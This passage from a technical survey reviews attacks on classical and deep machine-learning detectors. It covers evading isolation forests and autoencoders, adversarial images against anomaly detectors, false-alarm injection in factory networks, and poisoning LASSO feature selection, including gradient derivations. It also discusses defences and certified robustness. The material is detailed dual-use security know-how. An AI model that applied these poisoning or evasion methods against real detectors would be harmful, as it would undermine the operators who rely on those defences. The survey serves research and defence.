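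An attacker who knows the trees can do better than trial and error. The relevant method comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected loan applicant, for example, the smallest change that would have led to a yes. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wanted to suggest only realistic changes, so they required the changed input to pass an isolation forest as well. They wrote the search as an optimisation problem with variables for the branch that the input takes in each tree:

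minimise cost(x, x₀) subject to: the classifier gives x the desired class, and the average path length of x is at least δ

x₀ is the original input, and δ is the path length below which the forest flags a point. An attacker trying to evade both a forest and a classifier has to solve the same problem. Parmentier and Vidal's solver found the optimal solution in about 1 to 4.5 seconds on eight datasets.

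The forest's effect on the size of the change needed varied widely between datasets. On credit card data, none of the smallest changes passed the forest, and requiring changes to pass raised their average size from 0.03 to 0.56. On a spam dataset, all of the smallest changes already passed, so the average stayed at 0.02. Parmentier and Vidal also mention a similar 2020 program by Kanamori and colleagues that uses local outlier factor instead of a forest, which may be the closest thing to a direct evasion test of that detector.

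Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, repeated the experiment on ten datasets with a faster solver and a forest of 100 trees. For every input, the solver found a change that stopped the forest from flagging it, in a median time of 9 to 43 seconds depending on the dataset. Neither study was designed as an attack, and both assume perfect knowledge of the trees. Each solution is also only a row of feature values, which an attacker would still have to turn into a real email or network connection.

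Attackers with less knowledge can use a surrogate. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) describes an attack that trains a generator to produce feature values that the surrogate classifies as normal. It then searches for changes to the real attack traffic that bring its features close to those values. The attacker may delay packets and insert harmless ones. The looser limits allow up to 50% extra packets and five times the original duration. The attack needs no gradient from the target, and the six target models included an isolation forest. Against Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, it did much better than random changes under the same limits.

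Koball, Wang and colleagues directly attacked an isolation forest and several supervised tree models in *Assessing Evasion Attacks on Tree-Based Machine Learning Models*, using traffic data from connected devices. The attacks worked on all four target models, but the isolation forest required much larger changes than the supervised ones. This is some evidence that the forest is more robust, though it can still be evaded.

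Zaman and Shahzad's own tests provide little evidence about their claim, because they aimed one attack at a neural network, the other at a random forest, and neither at the isolation forest. The attack on the random forest also estimates slopes from small changes to the input, most of which don't affect a tree model's output.

Under attack, the complete defence reached 84.5% accuracy and the undefended neural network reached 72.0%. But an undefended support vector machine in the same table reached 86.5%. The support vector machine's other reported figures match what it would have scored by giving every input the same label. If it did so, labelling every input the same way was more accurate than using the complete defence.

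### Inputs that an autoencoder rebuilds well

An autoencoder compresses an input x and rebuilds it as f(x). Trained only on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the detector uses the error ‖x − f(x)‖ as its score. The attacker looks for an input that still does harm but that the network rebuilds accurately:

minimise ‖x′ − f(x′)‖ over all x′ that the budget allows

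The network does have a gradient, so an attacker with perfect knowledge can follow it.

An autoencoder can reconstruct an input with low error even when the input is far from the training data. Suppose normal points have two equal features between 0 and 1, so they lie on a diagonal line. The simplest autoencoder stores each point as a position on that line. It rebuilds the point (4, 0) as (2, 2), an error of 2.83. If the attack only requires the first feature to be 4, the attacker can raise the second to 4 as well. The autoencoder rebuilds (4, 4) perfectly, although that point is further from the normal data than (4, 0) was. A detector based on distance from the normal data would still flag it. Deep autoencoders learn curved shapes instead of straight lines, but they can also accurately rebuild some points that are far from the normal data.

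*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) considered attackers who hide an attack on industrial equipment from such detectors. Around 2020, Goodge and colleagues proposed a defence called APAE, which changes how the autoencoder projects an input and how much weight each feature's error gets. APAE failed in later tests, described below.

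### Three detectors on the same traffic

*TANTRA* (Sharon, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests the same evasion attack on classical and deep detectors. The attack disguises malicious network traffic by changing only the time between packets. The attacker records normal traffic on the target network and trains a neural network to predict the gap before each packet from the sizes and timing of recent ones. The attacker then sends the malicious packets with the predicted gaps. This is a strict form of black-box attack, because the attacker never queries the detector or sees its output.

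Changing the timing alters much of the detector's input, which consists of statistics computed over recent packets. Sharon and colleagues tested eight types of attack against an isolation forest of 100 trees, an autoencoder, and KitNET, the group of small autoencoders inside Kitsune. The table gives the average share of malicious traffic that each model detected.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
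| Isolation forest | 51.87% | 4.48% |
| Autoencoder | 61.11% | 1.55% |
| KitNET | 70.61% | 0.17% |

Koball and colleagues describe their work as the first effective evasion attack on an isolation forest, but TANTRA appears to have achieved this already.

The isolation forest held up slightly better than the deep detectors, although it was the weakest to begin with. Without a disguise, it detected less than 10% of the traffic in three of the eight attacks. In the other five, the disguise cut its average detection rate from 81% to 7%. The remaining detections came mostly from three attacks, including an SQL injection (an attempt to slip commands into a website's database), for which the rate fell from 100% to 18%. When Sharon and colleagues extended the timing model's history from three packets to 50 or 150, the forest detected almost none of the traffic in the other two. They don't report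 this test for the SQL injection.

These figures don't show that isolation forests are inherently harder to evade, because Sharon and colleagues did not set the three detectors to the same false alarm rate. A detector with a lower threshold flags more traffic, whether malicious or not. They also set no numerical limit on the delays. They argue that an attack keeps working if its packets don't change, but a flood depends on speed, and one that arrives at the pace of ordinary traffic may no longer overwhelm its target. In most of the tests they edited recorded traffic. They ran only one attack over a live connection, against KitNET, which missed it completely.

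Sharon and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to recognise the disguised traffic as a countermeasure. The classifiers detected 46% of it on average but raised false alarms on 21% of normal traffic. They missed two of the four attacks in the test entirely.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also compares classical and deep detectors on the same data, but under poisoning.

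### Tiny changes to images

For image detectors, the changes can be too small to see. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors on 11 image datasets, ranging from small photographs to brain scans. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or by at most 2 in larger images. The main attack repeats the one-step gradient method 1,000 times, bringing the image back within the limit after each step.

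AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image. A perfect detector gets 100, and guessing gets 50. The attack lowers the scores of outliers and raises those of normal images, so it can push AUROC well below 50. At 0, every altered outlier scores lower than every altered normal image.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
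| Transformaly | 90.1 | 3.7 |
| EXOE | 86.5 | 0.3 |
| PatchCore | 80.2 | 2.3 |
| DeepSVDD | 71.0 | 12.5 |
| PrincipaLS | 68.4 | 31.7 |
| APAE | 63.0 | 9.5 |
| RODEO | 83.7 | 63.5 |

PatchCore and DeepSVDD use scores much like those of classical detectors. PatchCore compares parts of an image with stored parts of normal images, and DeepSVDD measures the distance from a single centre. But both measure these distances using features that a deep network computes, and a tiny change to the pixels can move those features a long way. An attacker can therefore move an anomalous image's features towards those of normal images without visibly changing the picture.

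APAE, the defence by Goodge and colleagues, did little better than detectors with no defence. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that some methods score worse in their tests than in the original papers because their attacks could make larger changes and targeted both normal images and outliers.

An attacker who can only query the detector does less damage than one who can use its gradients. On CIFAR-10, a query attack lowered EXOE's score from 99.6 to 68.3, while the gradient attack lowered it to 0.3. PatchCore's score fell further under the query attack, from 68.3 to 18.1.

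A related problem affects ordinary classifiers, which should ideally refuse to classify an image unlike anything they were trained on. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that leading defences against adversarial examples were more vulnerable when the attacker started from an unfamiliar image, because their designers had assumed attackers would start from a familiar one.

### Training with synthetic outliers

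RODEO, the detector by Mirzaei and colleagues, relies on adversarial training, in which a network trains on altered images so that it learns to handle them. This is difficult for an outlier detector because nobody knows in advance what the outliers will look like. Earlier methods used unrelated images as stand-ins for outliers, while RODEO generates its own.

It starts from the name of the normal class, such as "screw", and collects related words ("nail") and descriptions of defects ("broken screw"). An image generator then adds noise to a normal picture and cleans it up again while steering it towards one of those descriptions. RODEO discards results that still look too much like the normal class. Finally, it trains a classifier to tell normal images from synthetic outliers:

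minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x*, y), where no pixel of x* differs from x by more than ε

The maximum means that the classifier with parameters θ always trains on the altered version x* with the highest error L that the training attack can find. Here y is the correct label.

The synthetic outliers have to be varied and close to the normal images. Mirzaei and colleagues prove this for a simple case with bell-shaped clusters, where the error under attack grows as the training outliers move further from the normal data. Their experiments support this. On six of the datasets, RODEO scored 85.1 on clean inputs and 65.6 under attack. Those scores fell to 76.6 and 36.5 when they replaced its outliers with a standard collection of photographs, and to 54.8 and 7.1 when they used random noise.

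Mirzaei and colleagues also trained the same detector without altered images and tested it on six datasets. It averaged 93.0 on clean images, compared with 88.2 for the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training lowered the score most on chest scans of Covid patients, from 89.2 to 79.6, and raised it slightly on two simple datasets. Under attack, the version without adversarial training scored 0.0 on all six, so the synthetic outliers gave no protection on their own.

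RODEO averaged 63.5 under attack, which is far ahead of the other detectors but closer to guessing than to perfect detection. Its scores under attack varied widely between datasets, from 94.6 on handwritten digits to 33.8 on photographs of house numbers and 14.9 on industrial products with defects. On the industrial images, RODEO scored only 61.5 even without an attack, while PatchCore scored 99.6, so a factory that doesn't expect attackers would be better off with PatchCore.

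RODEO's averages under two other strong attacks, 63.8 and 62.6, were almost the same as under the main attack, which makes it less likely that the main attack missed the detector's weaknesses. A better attack could still lower these averages.

### Making harmless inputs look suspicious

An attacker can also try to set off false alarms, as Crussell and Kegelmeyer did by merging clusters of unrelated apps. This is simple with many outlier detectors, because the attacker can send something harmless but odd. In the isolation forest example, changing a normal value from 1 to 8 raises the score from 0.42 to 0.68. The image experiments also tried to make normal images look anomalous, but Mirzaei and colleagues report a single figure for both directions of attack.

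Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, carried out such an attack on systems that monitor factory networks. Their attacker controls one sensor but knows nothing about the model that checks its traffic. The attacker uses the sensor to send valid, harmless messages with a specially written topic and content in MQTT, a common format for sensor readings. Between 80% and 100% of these messages made the models raise an alarm.

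The models were originally very confident that such traffic was harmless. About a fifth of the normal packets in the best-known dataset of this kind are MQTT messages, and none of its 14 attack types use MQTT. Ahsan and Liu overcame that confidence without using gradients or a search.

Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Ahsan and Liu estimate that a small share of messages that trigger false alarms increased the delay in investigating real alerts from about 9.5 to 11.4 hours over a day. Training the models on these messages stopped the false alarms but made the models much worse at recognising several types of real attack.

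These models were supervised classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so the results don't carry over directly to outlier detectors. An outlier detector could be easier to trigger, since a message wouldn't have to resemble a known attack. Its operator also has no easy remedy. Raising the threshold stops the alarms but lets less well-disguised attacks through, and retraining on the flagged messages lets attackers gradually poison the detector.

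## Can an attacker decide which features are selected?

A company that retrains its malware detector may also reselect the detector's features, using files from outsiders. An attacker who can influence that selection may want the company to drop a feature that reveals the malware, or to rely on features that are easy to fake.

Most of the published attacks target three methods that select features while fitting a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. All three look for the weights w and the constant b that

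minimise (1/n) Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w)

Here yᵢ is the outcome for row i, such as 1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the average error, Ω is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) uses the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|wⱼ|. Ridge regression uses half the sum of their squares, ½Σwⱼ². The elastic net adds ρ times the first penalty to 1 − ρ times the second.

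When the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, LASSO moves each weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero, while ridge divides each weight by 1 + λ. The table shows three weights with λ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5.

| Without a penalty | LASSO | Elastic net | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

LASSO drops the third feature. Ridge never sets a weight to exactly zero unless it was zero already, so an analyst who wants k features takes the k with the largest absolute weights. The same ranking works for the other two methods. An attacker can therefore change which features are selected by making a weight zero, making a zero weight nonzero, or moving one weight past another in the ranking.

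### Finding the most damaging point

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, worked out how to poison all three methods by adding points. Their attacker wants the model to make as many errors as possible because it relies on the wrong features. For a single added point x_c with a fixed label y_c, the attacker tries to

maximise W = (1/m) Σ ½(f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ)² + λΩ(w)

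The sum runs over the attacker's m clean points, either the real training data or a surrogate. It leaves out x_c because the attacker wants errors on real files. But W still depends on x_c, since the defender fits w and b to the clean points and x_c together.

The attacker needs to know how W changes when x_c moves. The chain rule gives

∂W/∂x_c = (1/m) Σ (f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ)(x̂ⱼᵀ ∂w/∂x_c + ∂b/∂x_c) + λr ∂w/∂x_c

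where r is the slope of the penalty. For ridge, r is w itself. For LASSO, it is the sign of each weight, but at a weight of zero the penalty has a corner, and its slope there could be anything from −1 to 1.

The harder part is ∂w/∂x_c, the change in the weights. Refitting the model for every small move would be slow, so Xiao and colleagues use the fact that the fitted weights are already the best ones. At the best fit, two conditions hold:

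(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ + λrᵀ = 0

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) = 0

These sums include the attack point. The first condition also fixes the value of r at the corners. If the attack point moves slightly, w and b have to change so that both conditions still hold. Differentiating them with respect to x_c gives a linear system:

(A + λv) ∂w/∂x_c + μ ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n) [x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c)I]

μᵀ ∂w/∂x_c + ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n) wᵀ

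A is the average of xxᵀ over all points, μ is their mean, and I is the identity matrix. The term v is zero for LASSO, I for ridge and (1 − ρ)I for the elastic net. Solving the system once gives every derivative the attacker needs. Strictly, for LASSO the system should include only the features with non-zero weights, because a tiny move of the attack point normally leaves the other weights at zero.

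A case with one feature, no constant and no penalty shows how this works. Suppose nine real points have x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker adds a point at x = 0.5 with the label −1. The best weight is then 0.92, and the system gives its slope with respect to the added point's x as −0.21. Moving the point to the right therefore lowers the weight and raises the error on the real points. If feature values are capped at 1, the attacker stops at x = 1, where the weight is 0.8. Without the cap, the attacker could remove the feature with this single point by moving it to x = 9, where the weight is exactly 0.

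The full attack starts with several points and adjusts them in turn. For each point, it refits the model, computes the gradient and moves the point in the direction that increases W. If the point leaves the box of allowed values, the attack moves it to the nearest permitted position. It tries a full step first, then smaller ones until one passes a test for increasing W. (The printed test has the inequality for decreasing W, which must be a slip.) The attack keeps cycling through the points until W stops changing. Because it returns to earlier points, it is more flexible than an attack that adds points one at a time and never moves them again.

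### The test on PDF files

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. Keywords in a PDF show what kinds of object it contains, such as scripts or page layouts. Each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords appeared. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and repeated this with five random samples. They capped each count at 20 because a file with a huge count could otherwise dominate the fit, like the point at x = 9.

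The attacker added as many as 75 files, or 20% of the enlarged training set. LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%, and the errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Copying real files and flipping their labels did much less harm. The attack worked about as well when the attacker used a separate sample of 300 files instead of the real training data.

To see whether the selected features had changed, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007. If two lists each contain k of the d features and have r in common, the index is

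I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Identical lists score 1. Two random lists of k features, each drawn from the same d features, share k²/d features on average, and that overlap scores 0. With 114 keywords and lists of 30, the average is 7.9, so an overlap of 8 scores about 0.005, which is close to chance. An overlap of 15 scores 0.32.

Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 and the 50 highest-ranked features with and without the attack. The index quickly fell towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. They report that less than 5% poisoned data, or about 15 files added to 300 real ones, made LASSO's choice of features almost random.

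Ridge was the most resistant. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it spreads the weights more evenly, so each training point matters less. Ridge may also be more resistant because the matrix in its linear system contains the extra term λI, absent for LASSO, which makes the weights respond less when an attack point moves.

The results of Xiao and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that an attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection". An index of zero means that the attack scrambled the list of selected features, but the attacker in this test wasn't trying to get any particular feature in or out. A low index also doesn't prove harm by itself, because swapping one keyword for another that nearly always appears with it lowers the index but hardly affects the detector. A real attacker would also have to build PDFs with the right keyword counts and get the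 defender to label them as planned.

### Promoting and suppressing chosen features

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, studied an attacker who does have particular features in mind. This attacker sees the whole dataset and changes existing values instead of adding rows. If w⁰ are the original weights, the attacker tries to minimise

s Σ wⱼ² (features to suppress) − p Σ wⱼ² (features to promote) + u Σ (wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)² (all others)

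where s, p and u are positive numbers that set the priorities, and the total change to the data has to stay within a budget. The last term keeps the other weights close to their original values, so that the attack is harder to notice.

The corner in LASSO's penalty is a bigger obstacle here, because a weight at zero usually stays there when the data change slightly, so the gradient gives no information about how to get that feature selected. Li and colleagues therefore smooth the corner. They bound each weight by −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ, penalise the sum of the bounds, and add the term −(1/t) Σ log(uⱼ² − wⱼ²), which keeps every weight strictly inside its bounds. The smoothed weights respond to small changes in the data, and they approach the ordinary LASSO solution as t grows.

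One test used LASSO to predict the octane rating of petrol from measurements at 401 wavelengths of light, with 60 samples. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths, left two others almost unchanged and promoted two that LASSO had ignored. On clean test samples, the share of the variation in octane rating that the model explained fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

In another test, a version of LASSO that tends to keep or drop all the measurements from a location together was used to predict temperatures in Brazil. The data were six measurements at each of 403 ocean locations. Without an attack, the most informative location was just off the Brazilian coast. The attack suppressed it and promoted a different one, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.55 to 0.37. A climate researcher using the result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which part of the ocean mattered.

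Li and colleagues also attacked a method that uses 30 sensors to find the direction of incoming signals. The attack hid a real source and created a false one. They write that the altered measurements look as though only normal noise had affected them, but the attack was allowed to change each measurement by up to 1.5, which is 15 times the standard deviation of the simulated noise.

So an attacker can decide which features LASSO selects, at least if they have perfect knowledge and can edit every record. Those conditions fit a corrupt insider or the publisher of a dataset better than someone who sends files to a malware detector.

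### Does the attacker need to see the data?

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) studied how much it helps an attacker to see the training data before adding rows. They used a simple attack on LASSO that adds k identical rows, each with a 1 in the column the attacker wants to promote, a 0 in every other column, and an outcome of 1.

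LASSO leaves a feature out as long as |xⱼ·e| ≤ λ, where xⱼ is the feature's column, e is the list of errors the model currently makes, and λ is on the scale that Deng and colleagues use. While the feature's weight is zero, the model predicts 0 for each added row, an error of 1, so each row adds 1 to xⱼ·e. The feature gets in once

xⱼ·e + k > λ

If λ is 100, a feature that starts at 60 needs 41 added rows and one that starts at 90 needs only 11. The feature already closest to the threshold therefore takes the fewest added rows to promote.

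If the irrelevant features have no real connection to the outcome, chance alone determines which of them comes closest in a given sample. An attacker who has the data can check which one it is, but one who knows only the distribution the data came from has to guess, perhaps among hundreds of thousands of features.

Deng and colleagues proved that, in some set-ups with bell-shaped data, an attacker who can't see the data changes the selected features at most 1% of the time, while one who sees it can do so at least 99% of the time. Such a set-up exists for any number of added rows and any choice of the two probabilities. Thakurta and colleagues had earlier proved that LASSO can find the right features despite a certain number of malicious rows. Deng and colleagues' result shows that this number can't be much higher if the attacker sees the data.

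The theorem needs a limit on the total size of each added row. Without one, the attacker could put a 1 in the column of every irrelevant feature and push them all towards the threshold at once, without having to guess. The paper's definition of the attack limits the sum of the absolute values in a row, but some later definitions limit only the largest value, which would allow this.

In an experiment with 300 rows and 500,000 features, an attacker who had none of the data needed to add many more rows than one who had all of it. The results were similar for two medical datasets, one on lung cancer in smokers (187 people, 19,993 genes) and one on heart disease (171 patients, 5,748 genes). Even with half the rows, the attacker could not reliably find the weakest feature. Partial knowledge of the data helped much more on MNIST images.

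This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose attack worked just as well with surrogate data. The difference is probably due to the number of features relative to samples. With 114 keywords and 300 files, the detector's weak points are likely to be much the same in any sample, whereas with thousands of genes and fewer than 200 patients, the weak points depend on which patients were in the study. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, the attacker with no data also chose a feature at random, so an attacker with surrogate data could probably do better on real data.

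Deng and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a defence, for instance by using cryptographic methods that let several organisations train a model together without seeing each other's records. Judging by their results, secrecy would probably help most when there are far more features than rows.

### Methods that score one column at a time

Filter methods rank features one at a time without fitting a model. No one seems to have published a poisoning attack aimed directly at them, but simple arithmetic suggests that they are vulnerable too.

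Suppose a filter method scores words by the difference between how often they appear in spam and in legitimate email. If an attacker adds 111 emails to 1,000 existing spam emails, every word that appears in all the new emails and none of the old ones now appears in 10% of the spam. Because the method scores each word separately, the same 111 emails can raise the scores of hundreds of words at once.

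Mutual information is another common score. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes a way to raise the mutual information between yes-or-no features without changing how common each one is. The attack targets models that generate data, but the method could in principle also raise a feature's score with the outcome. For example, a 100-row dataset might have 25 rows for each of the four combinations of feature and outcome, so the two are unrelated. If the attacker swaps the feature's values between ten rows with only the feature and ten with only the outcome, 35 rows then have both, 35 have neither, and the mutual information rises from 0 to 0.12 bits. Half of the rows still have the feature, so checking each column separately would not reveal the change.

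Researchers are still studying the poisoning of linear models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers regression, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests an attack on eight datasets, including one of spam emails. The second paper measures how much the classifier's performance drops, so it does not show whether an attacker could choose the classifier's features.

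### Do shorter lists make evasion easier?

Feature selection could also help an attacker who never alters the training data. Suppose two spam filters each add up the weights of the words in an email and block the email if the total is above 1. A spammer's email contains 20 typical spam words. The first filter gives each of them a weight of 0.1, and the second uses only four of them, with a weight of 0.5 each. Both totals are 2, but the spammer has to misspell ten words to get past the first filter and only two to get past the second.

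Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a shorter list of selected features also makes it easier to find a replacement that the filter doesn't use. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or "claerance" instead of "clearance". Earlier studies gave each attack a penalty of Σ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, the number of changed features weighted by their importance. Under this measure, swapping two synonyms gets a large penalty, although it hardly changes the message. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words and reduced the penalty for swaps within a group, which greatly lowered the estimated penalty for an attack.

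They tested four types of classifier on two email collections and a set of web advertisements. For the larger email collection, they kept between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 features. Without an attacker, the error stopped falling at a certain number of features, which is roughly the number a designer would normally choose. The best number tended to be higher when there was an attacker.

Li and Vorobeychik proposed two defences. The simpler one treats each group of interchangeable words as one feature, so that swapping them achieves nothing. It often beat existing defences on the larger email collection but did relatively badly on the smaller one. The other defence trains a linear classifier against simulated attackers while keeping LASSO's penalty:

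minimise α Σ loss(legitimate emails) + (1 − α) Σ loss(spam after the attacker's best response) + λΣ|wⱼ|

It did better than the alternatives on all three datasets. When the researchers allowed the simulated attackers more queries, the classifier used more features.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, whose work first appeared in a journal in 2016, build the attacker into the selection itself. They choose the set of features that maximises

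G + λS

where G is the accuracy without an attack and S is the average number of changes a malicious input needs to get through. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, and simulates attacks on each candidate set to estimate S.

They tested this method on spam filtering, selecting 100 to 400 words from a set of 500. Without an attack, the resulting filter caught about as much spam as one that used ordinary feature selection. When an attacker changed up to 20 words per email, it always caught significantly more than the ordinary filter. But an attacker who knew the selected words and had trained a surrogate model on 500 emails could still get past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

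Their second test used PDF files and 114 keywords, the same number as Xiao and colleagues. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any, since removing objects can break a PDF. The method mostly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files, which an attacker can't hide if they can only add keywords. It did better than ordinary selection in most cases, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge.

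Zhang and colleagues also tested whether evenly spread weights make a linear classifier harder to evade. Across 200 classifiers, they found almost no correlation between evenness and the number of changes an attacker needed. One possible reason is that evenness doesn't reflect the data, such as which words appear in spam.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu say in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) that their experiments disprove the claim that feature selection weakens security. They argue that it's unfair to compare models with different numbers of features by the total change needed, which should first be divided by the largest change possible. By that standard, the two spam filters above are equally secure, because the spammer has to misspell half of the words each one uses.

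Bao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, using LASSO's penalty to reduce the number of pixels from 784 to as few as 10. With 10 pixels, the total change the attacker needed was a third of what it was with all 784. They report that this total divided by the number of pixels was four times as large, but by their own formula it should be about 26 times, so one of these figures seems to be wrong. When the attacker instead minimized the largest change to any pixel, that change was ten times as large with 10 pixels as with 784. Accuracy dropped by about 4.5%.

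The disagreement is mostly about how to measure the size of an attack. Suppose a linear score is above the threshold by an amount g. If the total change across features is limited, the attacker should put all of it into the feature with the largest weight, and needs a change of g / max|wⱼ|. If the attacker can change every feature, but each only slightly, each must change by g / Σ|wⱼ|. Selecting a few features with large weights makes the first attack easier, while LASSO's penalty can make the second harder by keeping Σ|wⱼ| small.

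A spammer is like the first attacker, since every misspelt word makes the email worse and the spammer loses nothing by leaving alone the words that the filter ignores. Someone who wants to alter an image invisibly is more like the second. Bao and colleagues also found that the statistical difference between altered and genuine images was larger when the classifier used fewer pixels. That could help a defender who checks for unusual inputs, but it doesn't make the classifier itself harder to fool.

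### What the robustness proof for LASSO covers

The poisoning results may seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that LASSO is the same as ordinary linear regression made robust to noise in the features. If X is the data table, y the outcomes and Δ a table of noise with columns δⱼ, then

min over w of [ max over ‖δⱼ‖ ≤ cⱼ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ ] = min over w of [ ‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ| ]

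The left side is the smallest error a model can guarantee when someone may change each column by up to cⱼ. The right side is LASSO with a separate penalty for each feature. (It uses the error rather than its square, but this only changes the value of λ that gives a particular solution.)

The noise changes the vector of errors by Σ wⱼδⱼ, whose length is at most Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|, so the error can't grow by more than that. It grows by exactly that much if every wⱼδⱼ has the largest permitted length and pushes the errors further in the direction they already point. The worst-case error for any w is therefore ‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|, and minimising it gives LASSO.

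This also helps explain why LASSO drops features. Essentially, a feature gets no weight if the permitted noise could make it irrelevant. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) still gives this explanation. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) extends the idea to the elastic net, which protects against noise in each column together with noise spread over the whole table.

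The size of the change explains the apparent conflict better than whether the change is adversarial. Xiao and colleagues say that LASSO is robust to changes that are not adversarial, but this isn't quite right, because the theorem covers worst-case noise, which could come from an attacker. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) distinguishes small changes to the data, which this kind of theorem covers, from gross corruption, which robust statistics studies.

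The two are far apart in the PDF test. An inserted row can be treated as a change to a blank row. If the attacker inserts 75 rows with values of up to 1, each column can change by up to √75, or about 8.7. To cover that, every cⱼ would have to be 8.7, and LASSO would then give zero weight to every column whose length is less than 8.7. If the features recorded only whether a keyword was present, this would remove every keyword that appeared in fewer than 75 of the 300 files.

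Even for small changes, the theorem limits only the error, so the list of selected features may still change. Xu and colleagues prove that a method that favours short lists can't be stable, meaning that a small change to the training data can greatly change the result. For example, if two columns are nearly identical, LASSO tends to keep one of them, and a slight change to the data can make it switch to the other. The model's predictions may barely change, but an analyst who uses the list to find out which gene or which part of the ocean matters would get a different answer.

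## How robust are nearest-neighbour classifiers and learned distances?

Feature selection either keeps a column or drops it, whereas a learned distance can give each column more or less weight. The simplest way to use a learned distance is in a nearest-neighbour classifier, where the k closest training points vote on an input's label. The attacks in this section are evasion attacks.

### How far an input has to move

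The classical form, Mahalanobis metric learning, learns a matrix of weights M that stretches the space in some directions and shrinks it in others. The squared distance is d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀM(x − y). Suppose the nearest neighbour of an input x is a, which has the right label, and b is a training point from another class. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the smallest change δ that brings x as close to b as to a.

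The attacker needs d(x + δ, b) ≤ d(x + δ, a). Written out, this is

d(x, b) + 2δᵀM(x − b) + δᵀMδ ≤ d(x, a) + 2δᵀM(x − a) + δᵀMδ

The last term is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

2δᵀM(b − a) ≥ d(x, b) − d(x, a)

For a change of a given length, the left side is largest when δ points in the direction of M(b − a), and it then equals 2‖δ‖‖M(b − a)‖. The smallest change that works therefore has the length

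(d(x, b) − d(x, a)) / (2‖M(b − a)‖)

This is an ordinary straight-line length, because the attacker edits the input itself and doesn't care how the defender measures distance.

With a = (0, 0), b = (4, 1) and x = (1, 0), the smallest change under the plain distance is 9 / (2√17), or about 1.09. The attacker moves x mostly along the first coordinate, where a and b are 4 apart. If the learned distance gives the second coordinate a weight of 100, the difference d(x, b) − d(x, a) rises from 9 to 108, which makes x look much safer. But ‖M(b − a)‖ rises from 4.1 to 100.1, so the smallest change falls to 0.54. The attacker now moves x mostly along the second coordinate, where a and b are only 1 apart, and has to cover about half that gap.

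So a learned distance can halve robustness, but it can also increase robustness. A weight of 2 would have raised the smallest change slightly, to 1.12.

With more training points, the attacker has to bring x closer to some wrong-class point b than to any point of the right class. For each b, the formula gives one distance per right-class point, and the attacker has to move x by at least the largest of these. The attacker can choose the b with the smallest such maximum, so that value is a certified radius, a distance within which provably no change alters the label. When 11 neighbours vote, the attacker needs at least six from other classes for a majority against the right label, and can leave five right-class points among the neighbours. The certificate then takes the sixth-largest distance for each b, and the sixth-smallest of those values is the certified radius.

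### Why more data may not help

More training data can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that if k is fixed and the labels in a region are at all uncertain, the distance an attacker has to move an input there to change its classification shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

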